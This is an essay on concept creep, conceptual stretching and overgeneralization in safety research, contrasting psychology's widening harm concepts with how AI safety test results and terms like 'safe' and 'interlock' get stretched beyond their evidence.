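# Concept creep in safety research and the use of explicit scope statements

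## What a safety concept covers

Safety research is the study of how technical systems cause harm and how people can keep that risk acceptably low. Engineers have long practised it in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, and a newer branch deals with artificial intelligence. Researchers write definitions, prove theorems, design tests and develop methods. Each has a scope, which is the set of systems, conditions and harms for which researchers have defined it or shown that it holds. A definition of harm may include injury but exclude insult. A theorem about railway signal software may hold only if the sensors report the trains' positions correctly. A crash test gives a result for one model of car hitting one kind of barrier at one speed, and a method for analysing hazards may require someone to state the machine's purpose beforehand.

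People often apply safety results to cases the results don't cover. Someone may then rely on a protection in a situation that nobody examined. One proposed remedy is the scope statement, in which researchers write down what their claim covers and what it does not.

### Criteria and cases

In logic, a concept's intension is the set of criteria a thing must meet to fall under it, and its extension is the set of things that meet them. In *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, Collier and Mahon (1993) applied this distinction to the problem of what political scientists should do with a category such as "democracy" when they apply it to countries it was not designed for. They built on the work of Giovanni Sartori, who set out the problem in 1970.

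The definition of "harm" illustrates both intension and extension. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. These criteria are the intension, and the extension includes a burnt hand, a flooded cellar and a poisoned river. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity wrongs her, but by these criteria alone it does not harm her. Adding a criterion usually shrinks the extension, so permanent bodily injury is a smaller class than bodily injury. The assumptions of a theorem or method determine which cases it covers, just as a concept's criteria do.

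With these terms it is possible to separate three things that people tend to run together.

The criteria for applying a word can loosen, usually over years, so that it covers cases speakers would once have left out. Psychologists call this concept creep when the word names a kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that it has happened to "safety".

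People can also apply a word to a case that fails its criteria without changing those criteria. Sartori called this conceptual stretching. The word covers more cases but becomes less clear. A researcher who cites the ISO/IEC definition and then lists the bank's decision under "harm" has stretched the concept. If she had first added unjust treatment to the definition, and said so, she would have widened it. People make the same mistake with theorems and methods when they use them where the assumptions fail or where nobody has checked them. The general name for this is misapplication.

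A claim can overgeneralize without any word changing its meaning. Suppose an engineer tests a car's brakes only on dry roads and reports that the car stops within forty metres. Her report makes a claim about all roads from evidence about dry ones.

Each fault requires a different check. Comparing a word's older and newer uses shows whether its meaning has widened. Comparing a case with the definition reveals stretching, and comparing a claim with the sample reveals overgeneralization.

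Extending a concept is often justified, however. Collier and Mahon warn that scholars who apply Sartori's rules too strictly can abandon a useful category too early because a new case lacks one of its attributes. Some people in AI argue for a wider meaning of "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on bias and privacy then counts alongside work on catastrophes, and they argue that this would let people judge each effort on its merits. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe similar pressure from governments and researchers who consider a focus on physical harm necessary but not sufficient for AI. Such proposals revise the definition openly, so even readers who disagree with them know what the word now means. Fearnley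 and Habli, who trace the widening of "safety" in detail, decline to say whether it amounts to progress. The fact that a word used to cover less therefore doesn't prove an error. Anyone who alleges overextension has to identify the criterion that the new case fails, or the gap between the claim and the evidence.

### From a score to a headline

In a hypothetical test, a developer sends a chatbot 500 harmful requests, all in English. Most are single questions with no earlier conversation or follow-up, and the rest come after many harmless exchanges.

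| Kind of request | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Late in a long conversation | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All requests | 500 | 466 | 93.2% |

The chatbot failed to refuse 34 requests, 30 of them late in long conversations, which made up only a fifth of the test. The overall refusal rate of 93.2% also depends on the tester's decision to ask four single questions for every long conversation.

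A newspaper reports the result under the headline "The model is safe". Between the score and the headline lies a series of statements, each of which goes a little further than the one before it:

1. "The chatbot refused 466 of these 500 requests." This is the record of the test. It assumes only that whoever graded the replies could tell a refusal from an answer.
2. "The chatbot refuses 93.2% of harmful requests in English." The 500 requests now stand for all the harmful requests that English-speaking users make. For that they would have to resemble real requests in subject and wording, and in how many come late in a conversation. The test contains no evidence of this.
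3. "The chatbot refuses 93.2% of harmful requests." Hindi and Swahili have come in, without a single test question in either.
4. "The chatbot refuses harmful requests." The number has gone, and with it the 34 failures and the gap between 99% and 70%.
5. "The model refuses harmful requests." A chatbot is a model together with the instructions and filters that a company puts around it. The developer tested the whole arrangement, and the claim is now about one part of it, which other companies may build into products of their own.
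6. "People cannot use the model to do harm." This adds the assumption that a harmful purpose always shows in the request.
7. "The model is safe." The claim now extends to harms that involve no ill intent, such as a wrong dose in an answer to a worried parent. It also contains a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no count of refusals can supply that.

Most of these steps are overgeneralizations, and several look harmless on their own. An editor who cuts "in English" to save space may not realize that this changes the claim.

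Real test reports contain the same elements. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on the tests of a model) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy. It also states that each test consisted of one reply to one query and that this abridged evaluation was run only in English. Stating these two limits makes the figure informative, because readers might otherwise assume that it also covers longer conversations and other languages.

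Anthropic's later reports suggest that results from one kind of test can be a poor guide to another. In September 2026, the company found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer exchanges. Inferring a model's behavior from a chatbot's is just as unreliable. In tests for a July 2026 report, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than through the bare programming interface that outside developers use. The website adds a system prompt, which gives the model safety instructions before the user's first message. Although Anthropic was testing its own products, the results show the same model behaving differently in two setups, so "the model refuses" is an incomplete statement.

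A request does not always reveal a harmful purpose. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a malicious link or file. The email's text is ordinary. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Refusal tests will therefore tend to miss this kind of misuse, because the request looks like ordinary office work.

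The other two routes could produce the same headline. Suppose the developer's published policy defines a safe chatbot as one that refuses at least 95% of harmful requests in every kind of conversation it tests. This chatbot refuses only 70% in long conversations, so it fails. A press officer who calls it safe anyway is stretching the concept. Now suppose the developer rewrites the policy before the announcement to require a refusal rate of only 90% across all harmful requests combined. The chatbot passes with 93.2%, and the press officer's sentence is true under the new definition. The meaning of "safe" has widened, and a customer who remembers the old policy will misunderstand the announcement unless told of the change.

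### Safe from what, and where

The headline would be incomplete even with 500 refusals out of 500, because of what "safe" means in safety science, the discipline that studies accidents and their prevention across industries. The standard definition of safety in ISO/IEC (1990), an earlier edition of the guide for drafters of standards, is "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition has "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

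The definition of safety depends on context because it relies on the terms "risk" and "tolerable risk". The 2014 guide defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". A system is therefore safe when the probability and severity of the injury or damage it may cause in a given context stay within what society currently accepts there. Without a context, there is no level to compare the risk against, so the word "safe" has no meaning.

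In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) uses a gun to distinguish reliability from safety. If someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from himself, nobody is in danger. Doing the same in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable, because safety depends on where and how someone uses it. ISO/IEC make a similar point about household goods. The same product can carry a different risk at home than at work, because an employer can train workers and insist on protective equipment, while at home there may be nobody to do either.

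Standards bodies have tried to reflect in their vocabulary that safety depends on the setting. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has an entry on *safety* in electrical energy storage (2023), with a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". ISO/IEC caution that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and recommend replacing the word wherever possible with a description of what the thing does, such as "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) makes the setting part of the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

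Fearnley and Habli call this definition dominant, especially in industry, but not the only one. Leveson prefers to define safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, where the people with a stake in the system decide which losses count, and she puts less weight on probabilities. Koopman thinks the car industry's phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk", is too weak a standard, since in practice it means that a car is not dangerous enough for a recall. These disagreements are about which losses matter and how much risk is too much, and they don't support defining safety without reference to a setting.

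This definition is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adapts it to "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and any use has a context. But he observes that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or context because they are selling breadth, which leaves analysts with little basis for estimating how likely a hazard is to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot meaningfully ask whether an AI system is safe before specifying a context. Their clearest exception is sexual imagery of children, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements against them are unhelpful. That seems right about where to put safeguards,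 but it does not show that safety itself is sometimes a model property, because a safeguard inside a model can be worth having while the remaining risk still varies from one use to the next.

The setting includes what people will predictably do, whether or not the developer wants them to. ISO/IEC ask drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" along with intended use, so the developer of the invented chatbot could not dismiss the long conversations as abnormal if users foreseeably have them. If a dental practice installs the chatbot to book appointments and ends every conversation after three messages, the 99% figure is more relevant. In a companion app where teenagers talk to the same chatbot for hours, the 70% figure is more relevant. A scope statement would have to specify which of these uses the test was meant to inform. Even then, it would be unclear in both settings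 what an answer to a harmful request could lead to and how much of that risk the people exposed to it would accept.

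## Concept creep as psychologists define it

The term "concept creep" comes from Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne. In a 2016 journal article he argued that several of psychology's concepts had widened over recent decades, all of them naming something harmful or undesirable. He examined abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published long extracts from the article in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016), adding comments that are much more alarmed in tone than Haslam's text.

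Haslam thinks the range of cases a concept covers can grow in two directions. In vertical creep, a concept comes to include milder cases of the same kind, because a threshold drops or a criterion loosens. In horizontal creep, it comes to include a new kind of case or is applied in a new setting. His example of horizontal creep is "refugee", which once meant people who fled conflict and now also covers people who flee environmental catastrophe.

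In his account, addiction expanded in both directions. In the first half of the 20th century, doctors used the word to mean physical dependence on a drug, with growing tolerance and withdrawal symptoms. It spread horizontally to gambling and internet use, which involve no drug, and vertically to "soft addictions", habits that take some time or money but involve no sense of powerlessness. "Abuse" spread mainly horizontally. It first meant physical and sexual acts, usually by adults against children, and came to include emotional abuse, abuse between adults, and neglect, which is a failure to act.

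All six concepts still cover their older examples. A word that came to exclude milder cases would be contracting, as *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* points out. A word for harm that has narrowed therefore counts against Haslam's general claim.

### Bullying and trauma, criterion by criterion

When psychologists began to study bullying in the 1970s, they defined it strictly. Haslam and seven colleagues (2020), restating the theory of concept creep, note that these psychologists explicitly distinguished bullying from ordinary aggression between children. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) classify the later changes in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*.

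| Bullying in the 1970s | What later usage also admits | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Happens among children | Adults in workplaces | Horizontal |
| Takes the form of intimidation | Exclusion, such as shunning | Horizontal |
| Happens in person | Intimidation online | Horizontal |
| Is intentional | Acts with no intent to harm | Vertical |
| Is repeated | A single act | Vertical |
| Comes from someone with more power | Acts against people of equal or greater power | Vertical |

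Suppose an office worker once forgets to invite a colleague of the same rank to an online meeting. This meets none of the six criteria in the 1970s definition of bullying. Under a definition that loosens all six, it can count as bullying if the colleague feels shunned.

Haslam's 2016 article also describes a change that does not fit the table because it concerns who decides whether bullying occurred. Some researchers on workplace bullying dropped the requirement of intent and stressed the victim's perception instead. Dan Olweus, who had proposed the original criteria, wrote in 2013 that the targeted student should have the final say on whether there was an imbalance of power. Under this approach, the definition still requires an imbalance of power, but an outside observer can no longer check whether there was one.

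Whether an expansion counts as vertical or horizontal is open to argument. An unintended slight can hurt as much as a deliberate one, so removing the requirement of intent arguably extends a concept to a different kind of act rather than a milder one. Other concepts have lost this requirement too. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* recounts a claim by the sociologists Miles and Brown that "racism" first meant a belief in the natural superiority of some races and later covered any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, "intentionally or otherwise".

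In the late 19th century, "trauma" meant a physical wound, as Baes, Vylomova and colleagues recount in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (2023). In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association added post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual. Trauma now included psychological injury caused by a distressing experience, which is an example of horizontal creep.

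DSM-III counted an event as traumatic only if it would distress almost everyone and lay outside the usual range of human experience. Rape, combat, torture and natural disasters generally qualified, while bereavement, chronic illness, business losses and marital conflict generally did not. Later editions relaxed these requirements and included events that a person experienced only indirectly. Breslau and Kessler calculated in 2001 that DSM-IV's standard raised estimates of how many people had been exposed to trauma by 22% compared with DSM-III.

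To show how far the criteria have dropped, Haslam cites a definition from a US government health agency. The definition requires that a person experience the event as physically or emotionally harmful or threatening, and that the event have lasting adverse effects on the person's functioning or well-being. Haslam correctly observes that such an event need not be dangerous, unusual or upsetting to most people, but he gives little weight to the requirement of lasting adverse effects, which is itself demanding.

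*The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) describes four shifts in the concept of trauma over the past century: from body to mind, from extraordinary events to ordinary ones, from direct to indirect experience, and from individuals to groups. Only the shift towards ordinary events is plainly vertical.

### Measuring the width of a word

A case study depends on which definitions its author picks. In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) report what they describe as the first test of the theory's central claim. They collected 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals and measured how broadly authors used five words in each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s.

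The method assumes that a word with a broad meaning keeps varied company. A program first represents each of the 40,000 commonest words as a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, so that words which tend to occur in the same abstracts get similar lists. The researchers then draw 50 occurrences of "addiction", say, from one decade. For each occurrence they average the vectors of the surrounding words, which produces one vector per occurrence. The similarity of two such vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

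cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Fifty occurrences make 1,225 pairs, and the average cosine of these pairs is the measure of breadth. A lower average means a broader word. If every sentence about addiction mentions heroin or methadone, the average is high, and it falls if some sentences are about smartphones. The team repeated the draw ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

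They found that "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, while the breadth of "trauma" had been relatively static and "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. "Trauma" and "prejudice", both among Haslam's original cases, therefore did not broaden as the theory predicts. All five words changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s and progressively less after that.

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, repeated the analysis with a newer method of computing the vectors and added about 250,000 non-academic texts, including novels, newspapers and television scripts. In psychology, "trauma" and "prejudice" were again relatively static after the 1990s, while "bullying" broadened until the 2000s and then narrowed. Outside psychology the changes were less evident, and "bullying" hardly changed. "Prejudice" narrowed in psychology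 in the 2010s but kept broadening in general English. These results give only patchy support to Haslam's suggestion that broadened concepts spread from psychologists to the public.

Average similarity mostly captures horizontal creep, because a word could shift from catastrophes to minor upsets without appearing in more varied contexts. To measure vertical creep, Baes and colleagues took the words that occurred within five words of "trauma" in 825,628 psychology abstracts. They scored each word's severity using existing ratings, made by 1,827 people, of how unpleasant and how emotionally arousing English words are. "Murder" scores 13.76 and "calm" 3.78. The average severity of the words near "trauma" declined weakly from 1974 to 2017. The year accounted for about 7% of the variation in average severity, or 12% when the researchers counted only nouns, and the result for all words was barely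 statistically significant (p = 0.048). This measure rates neighbouring words rather than the events called traumas, so a growing literature on treatment and recovery could lower it even if the criteria for trauma stayed the same.

Baes and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that "trauma" had already crept horizontally, which is a stronger claim than the study supports. The study found that the word's associations had moved from physical towards psychological, but it described the word's breadth as relatively static.

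Studies of vertical creep in the words "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma" have also had mixed results, according to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024).

Fabiano and Haslam (2020) used official criteria for a more direct check. They pooled studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. If the criteria had generally loosened, more of these people would have qualified under the later edition. Haslam and colleagues report no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did expand. This weakens the evidence for vertical creep in Haslam's case study of mental disorder, but not the evidence for horizontal creep, since the manual did add new kinds of disorder.

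Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how broadly a person defines a concept. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (2020) started with 66 short descriptions of possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma, and kept ten for each concept. People who accept more of the cases as genuine get a higher score. In three studies, with 350, 301 and 341 participants, high scorers tended to be more liberal, more concerned for others and more prone to negative emotions, and they were more often women. These associations were weak to moderate. Related studies found that someone with a broad concept of bullying usually has broad concepts of trauma and prejudice as well, which suggests that a general attitude to harm underlies all three. Age made no difference, contrary to the common complaint that young people are oversensitive.

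The link between broad concepts and liberal politics may depend on which concepts researchers choose. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, by Harper, Purser and Baguley, reports that people across the political spectrum hold broad concepts when the topic is important to their ideology. A questionnaire given once shows how people differ from each other, but showing that concepts have broadened over time requires asking comparable people the same questions decades apart.

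### Why harm words might widen

Haslam's main explanation is cultural. He thinks Western societies have become more sensitive to harm and now object to conduct that earlier generations tolerated, and he sees a liberal moral agenda behind much of this. An analysis of Google Books found that the use of words for harm-based morality rose steeply from about 1980, which fits his timing but does not prove that anyone's definitions changed. Falling levels of violence may also have contributed. As open bigotry declined, psychologists extended "prejudice" to subtler attitudes. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed experimentally that people widen a category when its instances become rare.

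Some concepts widen simply because new phenomena need a name. Online bullying, for example, did not exist in 1975. Fearnley and Habli list such new phenomena among the causes of creep, along with political actors who broaden a concept to make an issue seem more serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls people who move conceptual boundaries for political ends "opprobrium entrepreneurs".

Haslam also suggests that a concept's success leads people to apply it more widely. Research on bullying in schools was successful in the 1970s and 1980s, which may have made the concept attractive to people studying offices in the 1990s. Baes and colleagues found some support for this idea. When "trauma" became more frequent, the severity of the words around it tended to fall in later years, even after they controlled for the general trend. But they fitted models with nine and eleven predictors to only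 35 yearly data points, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect.

### Gain or dilution

Haslam is ambivalent about whether creep is good or bad. In his article, he warns of "virtuous but impotent victimhood" and of turning everyday troubles into illnesses. He also says that each extension of "prejudice" was arguably well justified, and that he is not advocating a return to the narrower concept. Haidt is more hostile. He accepts that horizontal creep is often reasonable but blames vertical creep for shrinking the range of acceptable speech on university campuses.

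Michele Cascardi and Cathy Brown replied to Haslam in 2016 that widening a concept can be a meaningful expansion. Fearnley and Habli cite them for the point that broader concepts let people recognize suffering they had overlooked. The PTSD diagnosis, for example, made it possible for traumatized soldiers back from Vietnam to get respect and treatment for something that others had dismissed. Calling severe gambling an addiction likewise made new treatments possible. Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness look more favourably on seeking help, but add that one can interpret this as either a lower barrier to care or an invitation to overdiagnosis.

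Someone can defend concept expansion in general and still object to a particular expanded definition. In an earlier paper that Haslam cites, Cascardi and colleagues examined the broad definitions of bullying in US state laws. They warned that schools might have to report and investigate everything "from playground teasing and roughhousing to aggravated assault", and said that bullying, harassment and ordinary aggression call for different responses. A broad definition can help researchers notice neglected cases but work badly in a law that triggers investigations.

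The main worry about broad concepts is dilution, meaning that people may take severe cases less seriously if the concept also covers many mild ones. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, which reports five studies with 1,819 American participants. They showed people marginal examples, severe examples or a mixture, for workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. They expected those who saw marginal examples to regard the harm as less serious, and the title indicates that the results went in that direction. The studies measured judgements soon after people read a few examples, so they don't show whether a victim of severe bullying gets less help in a society with a broad concept of bullying.

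Broad concepts might also produce some of the suffering they describe. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", in which high estimates of mental illness prompt awareness campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret adversity as illness, and the estimates rise again. Blaming concept creep for this harm would require evidence that the concepts had broadened, and for anxiety and depression that evidence is mixed.

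### Does the theory fit a technical term?

Haslam's six concepts are everyday words as well as professional ones, and all of them refer to harms. Engineers use "safety" to mean protection from harm, and standards bodies write down its definition. Fearnley and Habli nonetheless apply the theory to AI safety. They credit the 2019 corpus study by Vylomova and colleagues with clarifying that creep can affect protective concepts such as care, compassion and safety. But that study mentions "safety" only once, as a hypothetical case for future research, and did not measure it. It also leaves open whether harm words widen more than other words.

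Concept creep could plausibly spread from harm to safety, because the standard definition of safety contains the word "harm". If "harm" widens, safety research covers more topics, even if nobody edits the definition, but fewer systems can be called safe. For example, once the bank's discriminatory loan refusal counts as a harm, research on lending software becomes safety research, but software that treats applicants this way may no longer count as safe. Widening Haslam's concept of bullying doesn't have these opposing effects, since it only makes more acts count as bullying.

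The measurements also transfer badly. In a collection of texts about cars, medicines and chatbots, "safety" would appear in very different contexts, so its average similarity would be low even if every author were using the ISO/IEC definition. Applying the word to a new field would therefore look like a change in its meaning. Fearnley and Habli instead compare definitions, with safety science as the baseline and recent writing on AI as the contrast. They acknowledge that this tracks a move from safety in general to AI safety in particular as well as a change over time, so the definitions could differ even if neither profession had changed its usage.

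Haslam's distinction between milder cases and new kinds of case is still useful for a technical term. So is his list of causes, since AI does produce harms that need names. His general prediction that harm concepts widen is less useful, because so many of his own examples did not follow it. For a term with written criteria, the best model is the DSM comparison, which applies the old and new definitions to the same cases. Critics had complained for years that psychiatric criteria were loosening across all diagnoses, but it took that comparison to show which ones had expanded.

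## Stretching a concept and extending it legitimately

Written criteria also make it easier to catch conceptual stretching, the use of a word for cases that don't meet its definition. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) described how this happened in his own field. Political scientists wanted to compare all the world's states, which had numbered about 80 in 1946 and which he expected to reach 150 before long, but their vocabulary came from Western experience. Most took the easiest course, he argued, and used the old words more vaguely.

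Sartori saw two ways to make a concept cover more cases. A scholar can remove one of its criteria and leave the rest as precise as before, or keep all the criteria but blur their meaning until the new cases seem to fit. The second way is stretching, in which, in Sartori's words, "the denotation is extended by obfuscating the connotation" (denotation and connotation are other names for extension and intension). Stretching need not be dishonest, and Sartori thought that some scholars did it deliberately to rid their concepts of value judgements, but that the profession had mostly drifted into it.

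His example of the first way comes from the sociologist Neil Smelser. A scholar who compares civil services has nothing to compare in a society without a formal state. "Administration" fits more societies, and Max Weber's term "staff" fits more still, because each term has fewer criteria than the one before. As Mair (2008) puts it, scholars have to lighten their concepts so that the concepts can travel farther.

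### A ladder for "interlock"

Sartori arranged such terms on a ladder of abstraction, where the terms at the top have few criteria and cover many cases. The engineering term "interlock" fits on such a ladder. An interlock prevents a machine from doing something dangerous until some condition holds. In the table, which uses simplified definitions, each term keeps all the criteria of the term above it and adds one.

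| Term | Criterion added | A case that fits this term but not the next one down |
|---|---|---|
| Protective measure | Reduces the risk of harm | A training course |
| Safeguard | Is part of the product | An airbag |
| Preventive safeguard | Acts before anything has gone wrong | A chatbot's refusals |
| Interlock | Blocks the dangerous action outright until a set condition holds | A car that won't start until the driver passes a breath test |
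| Door interlock | The condition is a closed door | (lowest term: a microwave oven that won't heat while open) |

The chatbot in the earlier example refused 99% of single harmful questions but only 70% of those late in long conversations. Suppose its maker advertises "an interlock against harmful requests". A hospital manager who knows the word from X-ray machines will assume that harmful answers are impossible. The maker has stretched the concept, because the refusals are part of the product and reduce the risk in advance, but they don't make harmful answers impossible. The more general term "preventive safeguard" would have been accurate, though less impressive.

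Sartori rejected the kind of argument the maker might offer in reply, that the difference is only one of degree because door switches fail too. He held that we can ask which of two things has more of an attribute only after establishing that both have it. A switch that lets the oven run with its door open is broken, but the chatbot gave way in 30 of 100 long conversations with nothing broken. The chatbot would also fail a numerical definition, such as one requiring an interlock to block 99.999% of attempts.

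A concept can legitimately be made more general only up to a point. Sartori wanted even the broadest concept to keep at least one fairly precise attribute or, failing that, to exclude something. He complained that political scientists who made "group" their universal category never said what was not a group, so no observation could count against them. "Protective measure" would have the same problem if a company counted its mission statement as one.

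Stretching a concept also spoils statistics about it. Sartori (1991), in *Comparing and Miscomparing*, used the term "cat-dogs" for aggregates that don't exist in reality and about which no general law can hold. For example, if a regulator averaged the failure rates of door switches and chatbots because their makers had listed both as "interlocks", the average would describe neither.

The method assumes that all members of a category share its defining attributes, but the members of some useful categories don't. Collier and Mahon imagine six cases and six attributes, where each case lacks a different attribute. A researcher lists the five attributes of the first case, then crosses off any that a later case lacks. By the sixth case she has none left and gives up the category, although any two of the cases share four attributes. Collier and Mahon think that labor relations in Argentina, Brazil,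 Chile and Mexico, which scholars call corporatist, may form a category of this kind. They would let her keep the category if she can explain why the attributes belong together. This is a fair exception, but it doesn't justify the advertisement, because people buy interlocks for outright blocking.

### Naming the missing attribute

A researcher who moves to a more general concept avoids stretching but loses detail. "Preventive safeguard" covers so many devices that a buyer learns little from it. In *Democracy with Adjectives*, Collier and Levitsky (1997) found that scholars of newly democratic countries had faced the same problem and responded by coining hundreds of qualified terms. Many of these are what Collier and Levitsky call diminished subtypes, in which the adjective indicates which attribute of democracy a country lacks.

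Their working definition of democracy requires fully contested elections, full suffrage, no massive fraud and effective civil liberties. Britain and the United States met it in the mid-1990s, and Guatemala probably didn't. A scholar could climb the ladder and call all three "electoral regimes", but that would hide the difference. "Illiberal democracy" applies only to Guatemala and specifies that its civil liberties are incomplete. Similarly, a "male democracy" lacks full suffrage, and a "controlled democracy" lacks full contestation, for example because the government has banned an important party.

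"Parliamentary democracy" looks like the same kind of phrase, but a parliamentary democracy has every attribute of a democracy and one more. The later *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research* (2009) puts such full instances in a "kind hierarchy" and the diminished ones in a part–whole hierarchy.

Grammar alone doesn't show whether a phrase describes a complete or an incomplete instance of a concept. Collier and Levitsky point out that readers can't tell unless the scholar has stated the underlying definition. For example, an "English-language safety test" is complete if the definition requires testing in any one language, but incomplete if it requires testing in every language in which the product is sold.

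The chatbot's maker could therefore advertise a "bypassable interlock". That is more honest than "interlock", but the noun still supplies most of the appeal. Collier and Levitsky see this risk in political science, citing "facade democracy", where the adjective contradicts the noun, and Colombia between 1958 and 1974. Scholars had proposed calling Colombia a "restricted", "controlled", "limited" or "oligarchical" democracy, but Bruce Bagley rejected all of these terms and classified its government as a form of authoritarianism. Collier and Levitsky also worry that scholars will multiply terms that mean roughly the same thing. A diminished subtype seems most useful when the case has most of what readers expect from the noun. For the chatbot, the plainer "preventive safeguard", with the refusal rates attached, is the better choice.

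### Creep, equivocation and the motte-and-bailey

Repeated stretching can cause concept creep. Suppose a hospital's rules tell nurses to log an "incident" only when a mistake injures a patient. Nurses who also log wrong doses that a colleague caught in time are stretching the concept. If enough of them do this without objection, the hospital may rewrite the rules to match. "Incident" will then have crept towards milder cases, and nurses who log caught doses will be applying it correctly.

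Equivocation is a fault in an argument, and it can occur even when each sense of the word is legitimate. Suppose a supplier tells a school board that its model is safe, that schools may use safe models, and that schools may therefore use this one. The first statement is true if "safe" means that thieves can't copy the model's files, and the second is true if it means that the model is unlikely to harm pupils. The board can check the argument by replacing "safe" with the same definition in both statements. Either definition makes one of them false or unsupported.

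*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends separate terms for the facets of "intelligence", such as learning and abstraction, to make disputes easier to untangle. *Rigor in AI* (2025) adds that many technical terms in the field carry over meanings from human life or from other disciplines. For instance, researchers may describe a program's "imagination" without considering whether it corresponds to the human faculty, and readers then take the claim to mean more than it does. A reader who draws conclusions about human imagination from the program's "imagination" has equivocated, even if the researchers drew no such conclusions.

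The motte-and-bailey move takes place over several exchanges. Someone makes a bold claim that is hard to defend, and when challenged, retreats to a modest claim that almost nobody would dispute, then returns to the bold claim once the challenge has passed. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the move after a type of medieval castle whose owner lives on pleasant land (the bailey) and retreats to a stone tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a blog post that helped to spread the idea, gives the example of "reality is socially constructed". The modest sense is that people experience the world through their society's categories, so one culture may call a shade blue and another green. Shackel complains that writers also use such phrases to suggest that there is no objective truth, and fall back on the modest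 sense when someone objects.

Suppose an advertisement calls a talking toy "safe for children". A journalist finds that the toy will explain how to light matches. The company answers that it only meant the toy has no small parts to swallow, and the toy has none. A month later, it runs the same advertisement again. Repeating the claim makes this a motte-and-bailey. If the company had changed the advertisement to "no small parts", it would simply have corrected itself.

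The move usually relies on equivocation, as *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) observes in discussing Shackel's account. It can also rely on redefinition. Shackel quotes several striking statements by Michel Foucault about truth and power, along with Foucault's remark that by "truth" he meant a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition into those statements, they become ordinary observations about institutions. If the same substitution were made in the toy advertisement, parents would learn from it only that the toy has no small parts.

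Shackel overstates the point when he says that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. The diagnosis shows that the doctrine's supporters have avoided defending the bold claim, but that claim might still be true. The diagnosis also requires evidence that the same people make both claims. If an engineer at the toy company makes the modest claim and a shop assistant makes the bold one, they may just disagree.

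### When an extension is justified

Some extensions avoid these faults. Under Sartori's rules, anyone extending a concept must openly drop or rewrite a criterion, and the new version must still exclude something. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider what the concept is for. They want "AI safety" to describe the field in a way people recognize, because a concept that strays too far from conventional understanding "risks simply changing the subject". They also want it to help reduce harm, so they see a practical reason to revise it if policymakers ignore useful research because the current concept excludes it. These aims can conflict, because widening the concept to reduce harm can make it less recognizable.

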